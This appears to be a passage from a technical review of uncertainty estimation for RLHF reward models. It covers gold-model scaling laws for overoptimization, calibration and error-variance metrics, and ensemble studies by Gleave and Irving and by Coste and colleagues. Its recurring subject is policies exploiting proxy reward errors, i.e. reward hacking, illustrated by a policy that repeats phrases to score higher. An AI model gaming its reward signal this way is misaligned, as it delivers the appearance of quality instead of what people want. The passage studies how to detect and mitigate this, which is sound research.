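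The data are also an obstacle, because each comparison comes with a label but not with the correct probability or the correct uncertainty about that probability. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) concludes that epistemic uncertainty lacks an objective ground truth. Ordinary probabilities are easier to test, because a forecaster minimises expected log-loss by reporting the true ones. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved a general negative result, which suggests that no loss function rewards honest reports of epistemic uncertainty in the same way.

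### A larger model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by treating an existing reward model's score as the true reward. The model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Using people instead of the gold model would have required far too many judgments.

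They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, after shifting every reward model so that the starting policy scored zero on average. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but in both formulas α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), but it cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

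The constant β, which mostly reflects the move out of the training distribution, shrank smoothly as the proxy reward models grew. A good uncertainty penalty should also lower β.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

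### Measuring distance in best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, researchers usually calculate the KL divergence with a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

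The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is about 3.2 nats for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. It grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so the number of responses needed rises exponentially with distance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at n = 12,500. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

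The formula assumes that the policy almost never writes the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a policy can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. This condition is realistic for long answers but fails for yes-or-no questions.

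KL divergence is also a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues advise against it because they found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same amount of optimization.

### What a gold score can establish

A gold setup tests uncertainty where it matters, on responses that an optimizer has selected. But a penalty can help simply by holding the policy back. Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and that it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy. A useful uncertainty penalty should therefore raise the peak of the gold curve. If the gold score only falls later, or is higher after a fixed number of training steps, the policy may just have moved less.

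A recent study helps to judge how much a higher peak is worth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), and the fit explained about 95% to 99% of the variance. (For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well.) Their theory gives a gain proportional to

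$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where K is the KL budget. Under that law, a method that raised the peak by 10% at 50,000 comparisons would be worth about as much as collecting ten times the data.

The main weakness of all these setups is that the gold reward model is itself a model. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to real raters because there is "substantial correlation between RMs [reward models]". In their experiments, both the gold model and the proxies came from the GPT-3 family. If both overrated long answers, a policy that wrote longer and longer answers would appear to improve, and an uncertainty penalty that correctly flagged those answers would lower the gold score. The gold model also has to judge the strange text that heavy optimization produces, which is unlikely to resemble its training data.

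Coste and colleagues reduced the overlap by using a gold model and proxies from different model families. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters, but random flips do not imitate errors that raters share. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Tasks whose answers a program can check, such as the school mathematics problems that Yu, Wu and Block used, avoid the problem but cover only a small part of what people ask for.

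### Held-out likelihood and calibration error

Other checks need only human comparisons that the reward model did not train on. Held-out likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the picks people made, and researchers usually report it as the log-loss, the average of −log p. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the predictions into bins by predicted probability and compute

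$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,f_m - p_m\,\big|$$

where |B_m| is the number of comparisons in bin m, n the total number, f_m the fraction of them in which the response in question won, and p_m the average predicted probability. *RewardUQ* counts every comparison twice, once in each order. If the picked response always came first, every frequency would be 100%.

A reward model can have zero calibration error even when its confidence does not separate its good predictions from its bad ones. For example, a model might assign a 70% probability, in every comparison, that the response it scores higher is the preferred one. If it is right in all of the familiar comparisons but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds are equally common, it is right 70% of the time overall and its calibration error is zero.

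The log-loss in this example is 0.61. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known decomposition of the log-loss into a calibration part, an irreducible part due to random labels, and a grouping loss, which arises when cases with different true probabilities get the same score. Here the calibration part is 0, the irreducible part is 0.34 and the grouping loss is 0.27. The log-loss therefore does include the loss from what the model hasn't learned, but on real data nobody knows the irreducible part, and a perfect model of very noisy raters could also have a log-loss of 0.61.

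Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, especially under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates a lower bound on this loss for language models by splitting answers with the same confidence into subgroups and comparing their error rates. For a reward model, the subgroups could be short and long responses, or responses from different policies.

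Both measures are also weak tests of epistemic uncertainty because it barely affects the predictions they score. Suppose that response A leads response B by 2 points, that B's reward is known exactly, and that A's reward has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. Without the variance, the predicted preference for A is σ(2), or about 0.88. Averaging over the distribution lowers it to about 0.84. If 0.84 is correct, accounting for the uncertainty improves the log-loss by only 0.006, from about 0.44 to 0.43. It would take about 1,500 comparisons exactly like this one for that improvement to reach two standard errors. Accuracy would not change, because both predictions favour A. However, subtracting the variance from A's reward as a penalty would cut its lead in half.

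If the two rewards are equal, the variance has no effect on the prediction, which stays at 50% however uncertain the model is. A better test is to score predictions of several labels at once, as *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proposes. The split vote and the unfamiliar pair from earlier both give 50% for a single rater, but the chance that two raters agree is 50% for the split vote and 91% for the unfamiliar pair. The unfamiliar pair's reward difference is either +3 or −3, so whichever response is better, both raters will probably pick it. In the paper's experiment, adding a small uncertainty network to an image classifier barely changed the log-loss on single labels but greatly improved it on joint predictions.

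For reward models, the direct version of this test requires at least two labels per comparison, which preference datasets often lack. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that this shortage also limits training, because a model given one label per input can learn only its total uncertainty unless the developer makes further assumptions about the data.

### Error–variance correlation and coverage

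If a gold model supplies the true rewards, researchers can compare each stated uncertainty with the actual error. The error–variance correlation ranks the test items by stated variance, ranks them again by error, and measures how well the two rankings agree. With N items and no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where δᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

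Coverage is the fraction of items for which the truth lies within the stated interval. For a Gaussian uncertainty, an interval of two standard deviations on each side should contain the true reward about 95% of the time. An example with five responses shows how different the two measures are:

| Response | Actual error | Stated SD | Error within 2 SD? | SD after multiplying the variance by 100 | Error within 2 SD? |
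|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.05 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | no | 2 | yes |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | no | 1 | yes |
| D | 1.5 | 0.4 | no | 4 | yes |
| E | 3.0 | 1.0 | no | 10 | yes |

The rankings differ only in the order of B and C, so the correlation is 0.9. Multiplying every variance by 100 doesn't change the ranking or the correlation, but it raises coverage from 0% to 100%. The original intervals are far too narrow, and the new ones are too wide.

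Coverage, by contrast, can be correct even when the intervals don't show which responses to distrust. A developer could give every response an interval of the same width and widen them all until they covered 95% of a test set. That 95% would not carry over to optimized responses, because optimization selects for overrated ones, whose true reward is more likely to lie below the interval. Measuring coverage also requires the proxy and gold rewards to have the same scale and zero point. Using differences between rewards removes the need for a shared zero point but not for a shared scale.

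Even a perfect method would not reach a correlation of 1, because its uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error and the actual error is random. For example, if the errors are Gaussian with exactly the stated standard deviations, and about two thirds of those standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median, the rank correlation between standard deviation and absolute error is only about 0.45. The correlation is higher when the standard deviations vary more, so correlations from different test sets are hard to compare.

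*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found a correlation of at most 0.36 between its ensembles' uncertainty and error. It measured both on preference probabilities instead of rewards, with error as the KL divergence from the true preference probability and uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across the ensemble. This choice can produce some correlation by itself. For the same spread in the reward difference, the variance of the probability is about 30 times larger for a toss-up than for a comparison with a reward difference of 3. For the same mistake in the reward difference, the KL error is also about 5 times larger for the toss-up. An ensemble that disagreed equally about every reward difference could therefore show a positive correlation even though its disagreement didn't indicate which reward differences it had wrong.

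### Accuracy on the most confident half

Selective accuracy needs only human labels. The researcher sorts the held-out comparisons by uncertainty, keeps the most confident half, and checks how often the reward model agrees with the raters on that half. In the earlier example with 70% overall accuracy, uncertainties that separated the familiar comparisons from the unfamiliar ones would give 100% on the confident half and 40% on the rest. Uncertainties unrelated to the errors would give about 70% on both halves.

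A method can predict errors well without measuring epistemic uncertainty, merely by flagging comparisons on which raters are evenly split. Any model will disagree with about half the raters on these comparisons, and those disagreements count as errors. An ordinary reward model already flags them, since it gives both responses nearly the same reward. A useful control is therefore to sort the comparisons by the size of the reward difference alone and see whether the uncertainty estimate predicts errors any better. *RewardUQ*'s ranking score gives credit for confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. It counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals of the two rewards do not overlap, so it depends on both the reward difference and the uncertainty.

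### Why a tuned penalty needs the right ordering

How much scale matters depends on what the developer does with the uncertainty. The usual penalty replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,u(x,y)^2$$

where u is the stated standard deviation and k a coefficient that the developer chooses by trial. If every variance is 100 times too large, a k that is 100 times smaller gives exactly the same penalized rewards. Tuning k therefore corrects any uniform error of scale, but no single k can correct a method that gives looping text a smaller variance than a good answer.

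The relative sizes of the uncertainty estimates matter as well as their order. If one response has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 3, a penalty on the standard deviation is 3 times as large for the second, and a penalty on the variance is 9 times as large. Both penalties rank the responses' uncertainty in the same order, but they can lead to different responses scoring highest. Yang and colleagues tried both penalties with a range of coefficients and found similar results overall, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. Coste and colleagues report that many reasonable coefficients worked for their ensembles.

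The scale of the variances matters if the developer cannot tune the penalty coefficient k. The theoretical penalty σ²/(2β) that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derived has no free coefficient, so variances 100 times too large would make the penalty outweigh the rewards. Tuning also requires a reliable way to score the optimized responses. In an experiment the gold model can provide the scores, but in practice a developer would need people to rate the responses.

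| Measure | What it needs | Ordering or scale | Use on optimized outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward under optimization | a gold model and an optimizer | mainly ordering, if k is tuned | yes, its main purpose |
| Held-out likelihood | human labels | both, but very weakly | only with new labels |
| Expected calibration error | human labels | scale of total uncertainty only | only with new labels |
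| Joint likelihood | two or more labels per comparison | both | only with new labels |
| Error–variance correlation | true rewards or probabilities, usually from a gold model | ordering | yes, with a gold model |
| Coverage | true rewards on the same scale | scale | yes, with a gold model |
| Accuracy on the most confident half | human labels | ordering, mixed with label noise | only with new labels |

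## The 2022 oracle-labeller test of fine-tuned ensembles

The correlation of 0.36 comes from one of the first direct tests of whether disagreement among language reward models shows where they are wrong. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving ran the test at DeepMind and published it in March 2022. They knew of no earlier work on fine-tuned language models that went beyond calibrating total uncertainty.

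Gleave and Irving mainly wanted to reduce the amount of human labelling. At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons take one person more than four years of full-time work. With a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, a developer could ask people to label only the comparisons that would improve the model most, a practice called active learning. Gleave and Irving also hoped to use uncertainty to stop policies from exploiting the reward model. Ensembles were a natural choice because Paul Christiano and colleagues had used one in 2017 to choose comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games, and it saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

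### Copies of one pretrained model

Each ensemble member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, a small model from DeepMind's Gopher family. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new linear head with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons. Their main model had 417 million parameters, and some experiments used models with 117 million or 1.3 billion.

The members differed in the starting weights of the head and in the comparisons they trained on. For each member, each comparison had an equal chance of getting a weight of 0 or 2, which stayed fixed throughout training. Each member therefore trained on about half of the comparisons, each counted twice, and any two members shared about half of theirs.

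Gleave and Irving used comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, with 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries for training, 50,719 for testing, and 2,284 comparisons of news summaries as the OOD test. These counts exceed the 64,832 comparisons in the original paper, and Gleave and Irving do not explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and monitored their work, but the labels are still noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

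Trained on all the human comparisons, single reward models agreed with the human labels this often:

| Parameters | Reddit test set | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| 417 million | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 64.8% | 65.9% |

All differences between the two columns are within the margins of error. News articles are a different kind of text from Reddit posts, but the reward models performed about as well on them, so this is a mild test of OOD behaviour.

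Gleave and Irving tested three active-learning rules, and none was significantly better than picking comparisons at random. They trained a 417-million-parameter model on up to 4,096 human labels, choosing each comparison from 16 random candidates. The rules picked the comparison closest to a toss-up, the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, or the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. The members' disagreement might have been a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty, or the rules might have used a good guide badly. The comparisons might also have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have helped much.

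### Labels from a known probability

To test the uncertainty itself, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. The oracle gives a probability that the first summary in a pair is better. They drew each training label at random according to that probability and trained the ensemble on a subset of the data with these labels.

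The oracle supplies a probability for every pair, so a split vote no longer counts as an error, as it does with single human labels. Any remaining gap is the ensemble's own error. If q is the oracle's probability and p is the ensemble's, the error is the KL divergence between the two predictions, written here with the oracle's first:

$$\mathrm{KL} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

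The uncertainty is the variance of the members' individual probabilities. Suppose the oracle gives the first summary a 70% chance, and three members give it 50%, 60% and 70%. Their average is 60%, the error is 0.02 and the variance is 0.01. On another pair with the same oracle probability, all three members say 90%. The error is larger, at 0.15, but the variance is zero.

### What a correlation of 0.36 amounts to

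The error–variance correlation was low throughout, rising from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Larger models did modestly better than small ones. The maximum of 0.36 came from the news articles, so the ensemble's uncertainty tracked error no worse there than on Reddit summaries. Resampling the comparisons seemed to help slightly at all three model sizes, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped. As in the three-weight example, resampling does not help with features that the comparisons lack.

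Gleave and Irving square the rank correlation of 0.36 and conclude that the uncertainty explains at most 13% of the variance in the error. Strictly, it is 13% of the variance in the ranks. If the ranks behave like those of two correlated Gaussian variables, then for two comparisons drawn at random, the one with the higher variance has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 58% for the three-member ensemble and 50% by chance.

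The 13% understates how well the ensemble does, since even perfect uncertainties would not reach a correlation of 1. However, part of the 0.36 may come from near-even comparisons, which tend to raise both the variance and the KL error. Ranking the comparisons by the average prediction alone would show how much, but the paper does not include this control.

Gleave and Irving extrapolated from the rise with ensemble size and guessed that thousands of models might be enough to fix the problem. The rise could also come from less noise in the variance estimates. With three predictions, the typical error of the estimate is as large as the variance itself, while with 42 it is about 22% of the variance. If this explains the whole rise from 0.25 to 0.36, a rough calculation that treats the members' predictions as Gaussian puts the limit for an infinitely large ensemble at about 0.37. Adding members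 makes the measurement of existing disagreement more precise, but it cannot create disagreement that this kind of training never produces.

Thousands of members would also need a lot of memory. In a 2022 interview, Irving estimated that fine-tuning a fifth of the weights of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, takes 28 gigabytes per ensemble member, or 28 terabytes for a thousand members. The paper suggests, but does not test, less demanding substitutes such as fine-tuning only the bias terms or using a hypermodel, a network that generates another network's weights from random noise and so imitates a very large ensemble.

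### Good calibration, poor separation

The same models were well calibrated against human labels, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. In the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, host Daniel Filan asked how this was possible when the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. Irving replied that calibration concerns total uncertainty, whereas the correlation concerns only the epistemic part: "we are calibrated overall, but we've failed to do the separation."

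An ensemble can fail this way and still be perfectly calibrated, like the single model in the earlier example that was always 70% confident. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction is 60% for every comparison in two groups. In one group, the oracle's probability is always 60%, so the error is zero. In the other, the oracle's probability is 90% for half of the comparisons and 30% for the rest, so the average error is about 0.2. The first summary wins 60% of the time in each group, so calibration is perfect in both.

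Useful ensemble members would agree in the first group and disagree in the second. The calibration plot uses only their average, so it would look the same even if they agreed equally in both groups, which would make their variance useless for locating errors.

Gleave and Irving think the label noise also explains why choosing the comparison nearest to a toss-up did not help. In many datasets the noise is similar for every comparison, so the comparisons with the most total uncertainty also have the most epistemic uncertainty. In the summary data, the noise varies a lot between comparisons and often outweighs the epistemic uncertainty, so the rule selects comparisons on which labellers are split.

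### The shared starting point

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Most earlier successes with ensembles involved networks trained from scratch, which can differ more. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained weights, but this also leads the members to make similar predictions on any text. If they are right, there is a trade-off between learning from few labels and estimating uncertainty well. They expected that several smaller models, each pretrained separately, might estimate uncertainty better than one large model.

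Their own experiment cannot confirm this, because every ensemble shared a pretrained model and there was no ensemble without one for comparison. In the interview, Irving called the paper a partial negative result. He thought the comparison with other domains was "a bit confounded by starting with the same model", but was not confident that this was the only reason. He also said the two of them had taken a while to find the right technical definitions for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues later tested the conjecture with separately pretrained reward models.

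Some evidence from the same year complicates the conjecture. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari, Irving and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on text-classification tasks. Ensembles and dropout did improve active learning, and so did an epinet. An epinet is a small network that takes the main model's features and a random input, and its output varies with the random input where the model is uncertain. When an epinet was used to choose which examples to label, BERT matched ordinary training with half as many labels. The ensemble members presumably all started from the same BERT, so an ensemble's disagreement can be useful even when its members share a pretrained model.

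These were classification tasks, though, and preference comparisons may be harder. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) again tests active selection of preference pairs against random selection, and notes that simple baselines can be competitive when the pretrained model is strong.

### Errors that the oracle shares

The oracle is also a fine-tuned language model, and the experiment measures error only as the difference between the ensemble's predictions and the oracle's. As with a gold reward model, mistakes that the ensemble and the oracle share don't count as error.

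The paper gives neither the oracle's size nor the model it started from, so it is unclear how much the oracle had in common with the ensemble. If they shared a pretrained model, any flaw in that model would tend to affect them all alike, and the experiment could not detect the kind of error that Gleave and Irving suspected ensembles of missing. The problem is probably worst on the news articles. If the oracle, like the other reward models in the paper, learned only from Reddit comparisons, its probabilities for news summaries are extrapolations, and the reported correlation of 0.36 measures how well the ensemble's uncertainty predicts its distance from those extrapolations.

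The simulated raters may also have been noisier than real ones. A well-calibrated reward model with 65% accuracy, like the largest in the table above, has an average confidence of about 65%. Two labels drawn independently from such a model for the same pair would agree at most 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the researchers on the summarization project. If the oracle was similar, its labels were less informative than human labels about which summary was better. A larger share of the ensemble's errors would then come from label noise, and a smaller share from gaps in the data, than for a reward model trained on human choices.

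Gleave and Irving also note that they tested only one task, summarization, in which random selection may be a fairly strong baseline, and only one method, ensembles. They did not run reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling against the ensemble, so the correlation was measured under a fixed shift, not under optimization pressure.

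## Ensembles optimized against a gold reward model

The weak correlation that Gleave and Irving measured did not settle whether an ensemble could still prevent overoptimization. Coste and colleagues tested this in October 2023, and theirs is still the main positive result for ensembles. Optimizing against an ensemble almost always gave a higher gold reward than optimizing against a single reward model, and in best-of-n sampling the more cautious ensembles did not overoptimize at all. But much of the gain also appeared when they averaged the members' scores, which does not use uncertainty.

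### Five small reward models and a large judge

The experiment followed the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, but with public models instead of OpenAI's. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The proxy reward models were also Pythia models. Replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head left them with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, came from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for studying RLHF.

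The gold model labelled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 instructions. Coste and colleagues trained some proxies on these labels and others on the same labels with 25% flipped to simulate disagreement among raters. The proxies reached 60–75% accuracy on validation data.

Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the random seed. Unlike Gleave and Irving, Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the comparisons, because training on less data raised validation loss and worsened performance.

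Even so, results varied by seed. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others did. A developer who picked the single model with the lowest validation loss could therefore have picked a worse one to optimize against.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Write r₁ to r_K for the members' scores of one response. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

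$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r_k, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(r_k-\bar r)^2$$

They call the second rule worst-case optimization and the third uncertainty-weighted optimization. In the third, the coefficient λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The worst-case rule has no coefficient, but it also depends on the spread of the scores. For five Gaussian scores, the lowest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule acts much like a fixed penalty on the standard deviation.

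Here is a made-up case with four responses to one prompt and λ = 0.5:

| Response | True reward | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B, a poor answer that one member overrates | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 |
| C, a poor answer that every member overrates | 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
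| D, an excellent answer that one member underrates | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, −2 | 2.8 | −2 | −0.08 |

Between A and B, the mean rule selects B, and both cautious rules select A. The variance penalty would select A for any λ above about 0.035, which fits the report that many coefficients worked.

The mean rule still offers some protection. The fifth member alone scores B 5 points above A, and averaging cuts that lead to 0.2. If the fifth member had scored B at 5.5 instead of 7, the mean rule would also have selected A.

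Caution has a drawback, since both cautious rules rank D below A although D is the best response. None of the rules helps with C.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big)$$

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. If the scores are Gaussian, it becomes the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. For response B, the exact formula then gives 1.22, while the variance penalty gives −0.68. The second value is lower than any member's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores can justify it. The variance penalty can therefore be far too large when one member's score differs greatly from all the others.

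### Results in best-of-n sampling

To find the gold reward for n below their maximum of 12,500, Coste and colleagues sorted all N responses to a prompt by proxy reward and averaged over every possible subset of size n. The response in position i, counting from the lowest, is the best of such a subset with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

This uses the samples efficiently for small n. At n = 12,500 there is only one subset, so the final gold reward comes from a single response per prompt.

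With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. These percentages depend on where the reward's zero is set, so they are hard to compare with other results. The worst-case and variance rules did not overoptimize in either setting, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

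The clean-label runs provide little evidence about whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe in best-of-n sampling without label noise. The 30% gain must therefore come mostly from better scoring of ordinary responses.

### Results in reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps, and ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of gold reward.

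A single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 for the same effect, and a penalty that strong significantly lowered the final gold reward. With noisy labels, the two cautious rules matched or beat the average single model at every KL coefficient tested, and their lead was largest when the coefficient was small. The results also held with 35% label noise and in a run of 10,000 steps.

They estimate the KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is accurate only when the policies are close. The divergences they plot for PPO, which reach 150, are therefore rough.

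They also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's responses during training. Under the mean rule, the variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold, but it grew by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. So members disagree more as an unrestrained policy moves away from the training data. The small growth under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the policy was trained to keep the variance low.

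### Ensemble size, proxy size and data

Going from three ensemble members to four noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth helped little in most cases. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons also raised the gold reward, and ensembles raised it further. Even with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy, the cautious rules clearly beat a single model. Coste and colleagues trained the policies for these largest proxies for 6,000 steps because optimization was slower.

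### A better average or an informative variance

A higher gold reward shows that the ensemble helped, but not that its members disagreed most where the scores were wrong, because averaging alone would improve the scores. Suppose each member's error on a response is the sum of a part b, common to all members, and a part that depends on the seed, with variance s². The mean of K members keeps all of b but reduces the seed variance to s²/K, an 80% reduction with five members.

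The ensemble's variance estimates s² but not b. It therefore mostly measures errors that averaging has already reduced, and it can reveal the remaining ones only if b tends to be large where s² is large. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the benefit of ensembles by the mean alone. It proves that the gains from optimizing a proxy carry over to the gold reward if the two rewards are close on the base model's responses, and then analyses how averaging several proxies brings their mean closer to the gold reward.

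Comparing the mean rule with the other two is the best available test of what the variance adds. Coste and colleagues measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts where the ensemble's final response had a higher gold reward than a single model's, so 50% means no advantage. The last column below shows the mean rule's lead over 50% divided by the variance rule's lead.

| Proxy size and label noise | Optimizer | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty | Share of the lead that averaging reaches |
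|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, none | best-of-n | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 68% |
| 44M, 25% | best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 95% |
| 7M, 25% | best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 68% |
| 1.3B, 25% | best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 94% |
| 44M, none | PPO | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 79% |
| 44M, 25% | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 78% |
| 7M, 25% | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% | 9% |
| 1.3B, 25% | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 47% |

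In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for at least two thirds of the lead in every row. The variance matters more in reinforcement learning, especially with the 7-million-parameter proxies, where averaging gave almost no improvement. This makes sense because best-of-n only selects among responses the starting policy could already produce, while PPO can lead to new kinds of text.

Many of the differences between rules are small. Win rates vary across the five single models by about 1 point in best-of-n sampling and by 3 to 4 points in PPO. Still, the variance penalty beat the mean in all eight rows, which would be unlikely if the variance were useless.

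The variance penalty may do more than hold the policy back as a KL penalty does. In the single-model runs, a KL penalty strong enough to stop overoptimization lowered the gold reward, whereas the cautious rules did not. The evidence is weaker when the mean rule also gets a suitable KL penalty. In the noisy 44-million-parameter PPO runs, the mean rule did best with a KL coefficient of 0.1, ten times what the other rules needed, and then came within 3 points of the variance penalty.

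The experiment gives even less evidence about the scale of the uncertainty. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, the formula λ = 1/(2β) gives λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues used 0.5 because it gave the best gold reward. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, though they note that the two coefficients need not be linked. Coste and colleagues had gold scores for the responses they optimized but did not report how well the variance predicted the error, which would have tested the ordering directly.

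### What the setup leaves out

Models of 7 and 44 million parameters are tiny, and Coste and colleagues asked for repetitions with larger models and other datasets. Every member also started from the same pretrained model, so errors that come from pretraining belong to b, which averaging does not reduce and the variance does not detect. One of the paper's sample responses seems to show such an error. After PPO with the variance penalty, the policy answered a request for an analogy for cloud computing by comparing it to a library, then repeated the words "access the data quickly and easily" four times. The policy trained against a single reward model gave an even more repetitive answer.

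The gold model provided the training labels and scored the results, so the test could not detect faults that the proxies had learned from it. Coste and colleagues also used gold scores to choose λ and, for the main PPO comparison, the KL coefficient for each rule. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used some human-labelled data, got less favourable results.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies that used similar ensembles with larger or newer models mostly got worse results. None of those described here compared all three rules, so they cannot show how much the variance contributes at larger scale.

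In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. Their baselines included ensembles of four, trained with the worst-case and variance rules. The proxy rewards rose, but most of the baselines, including the ensembles, still overoptimized.

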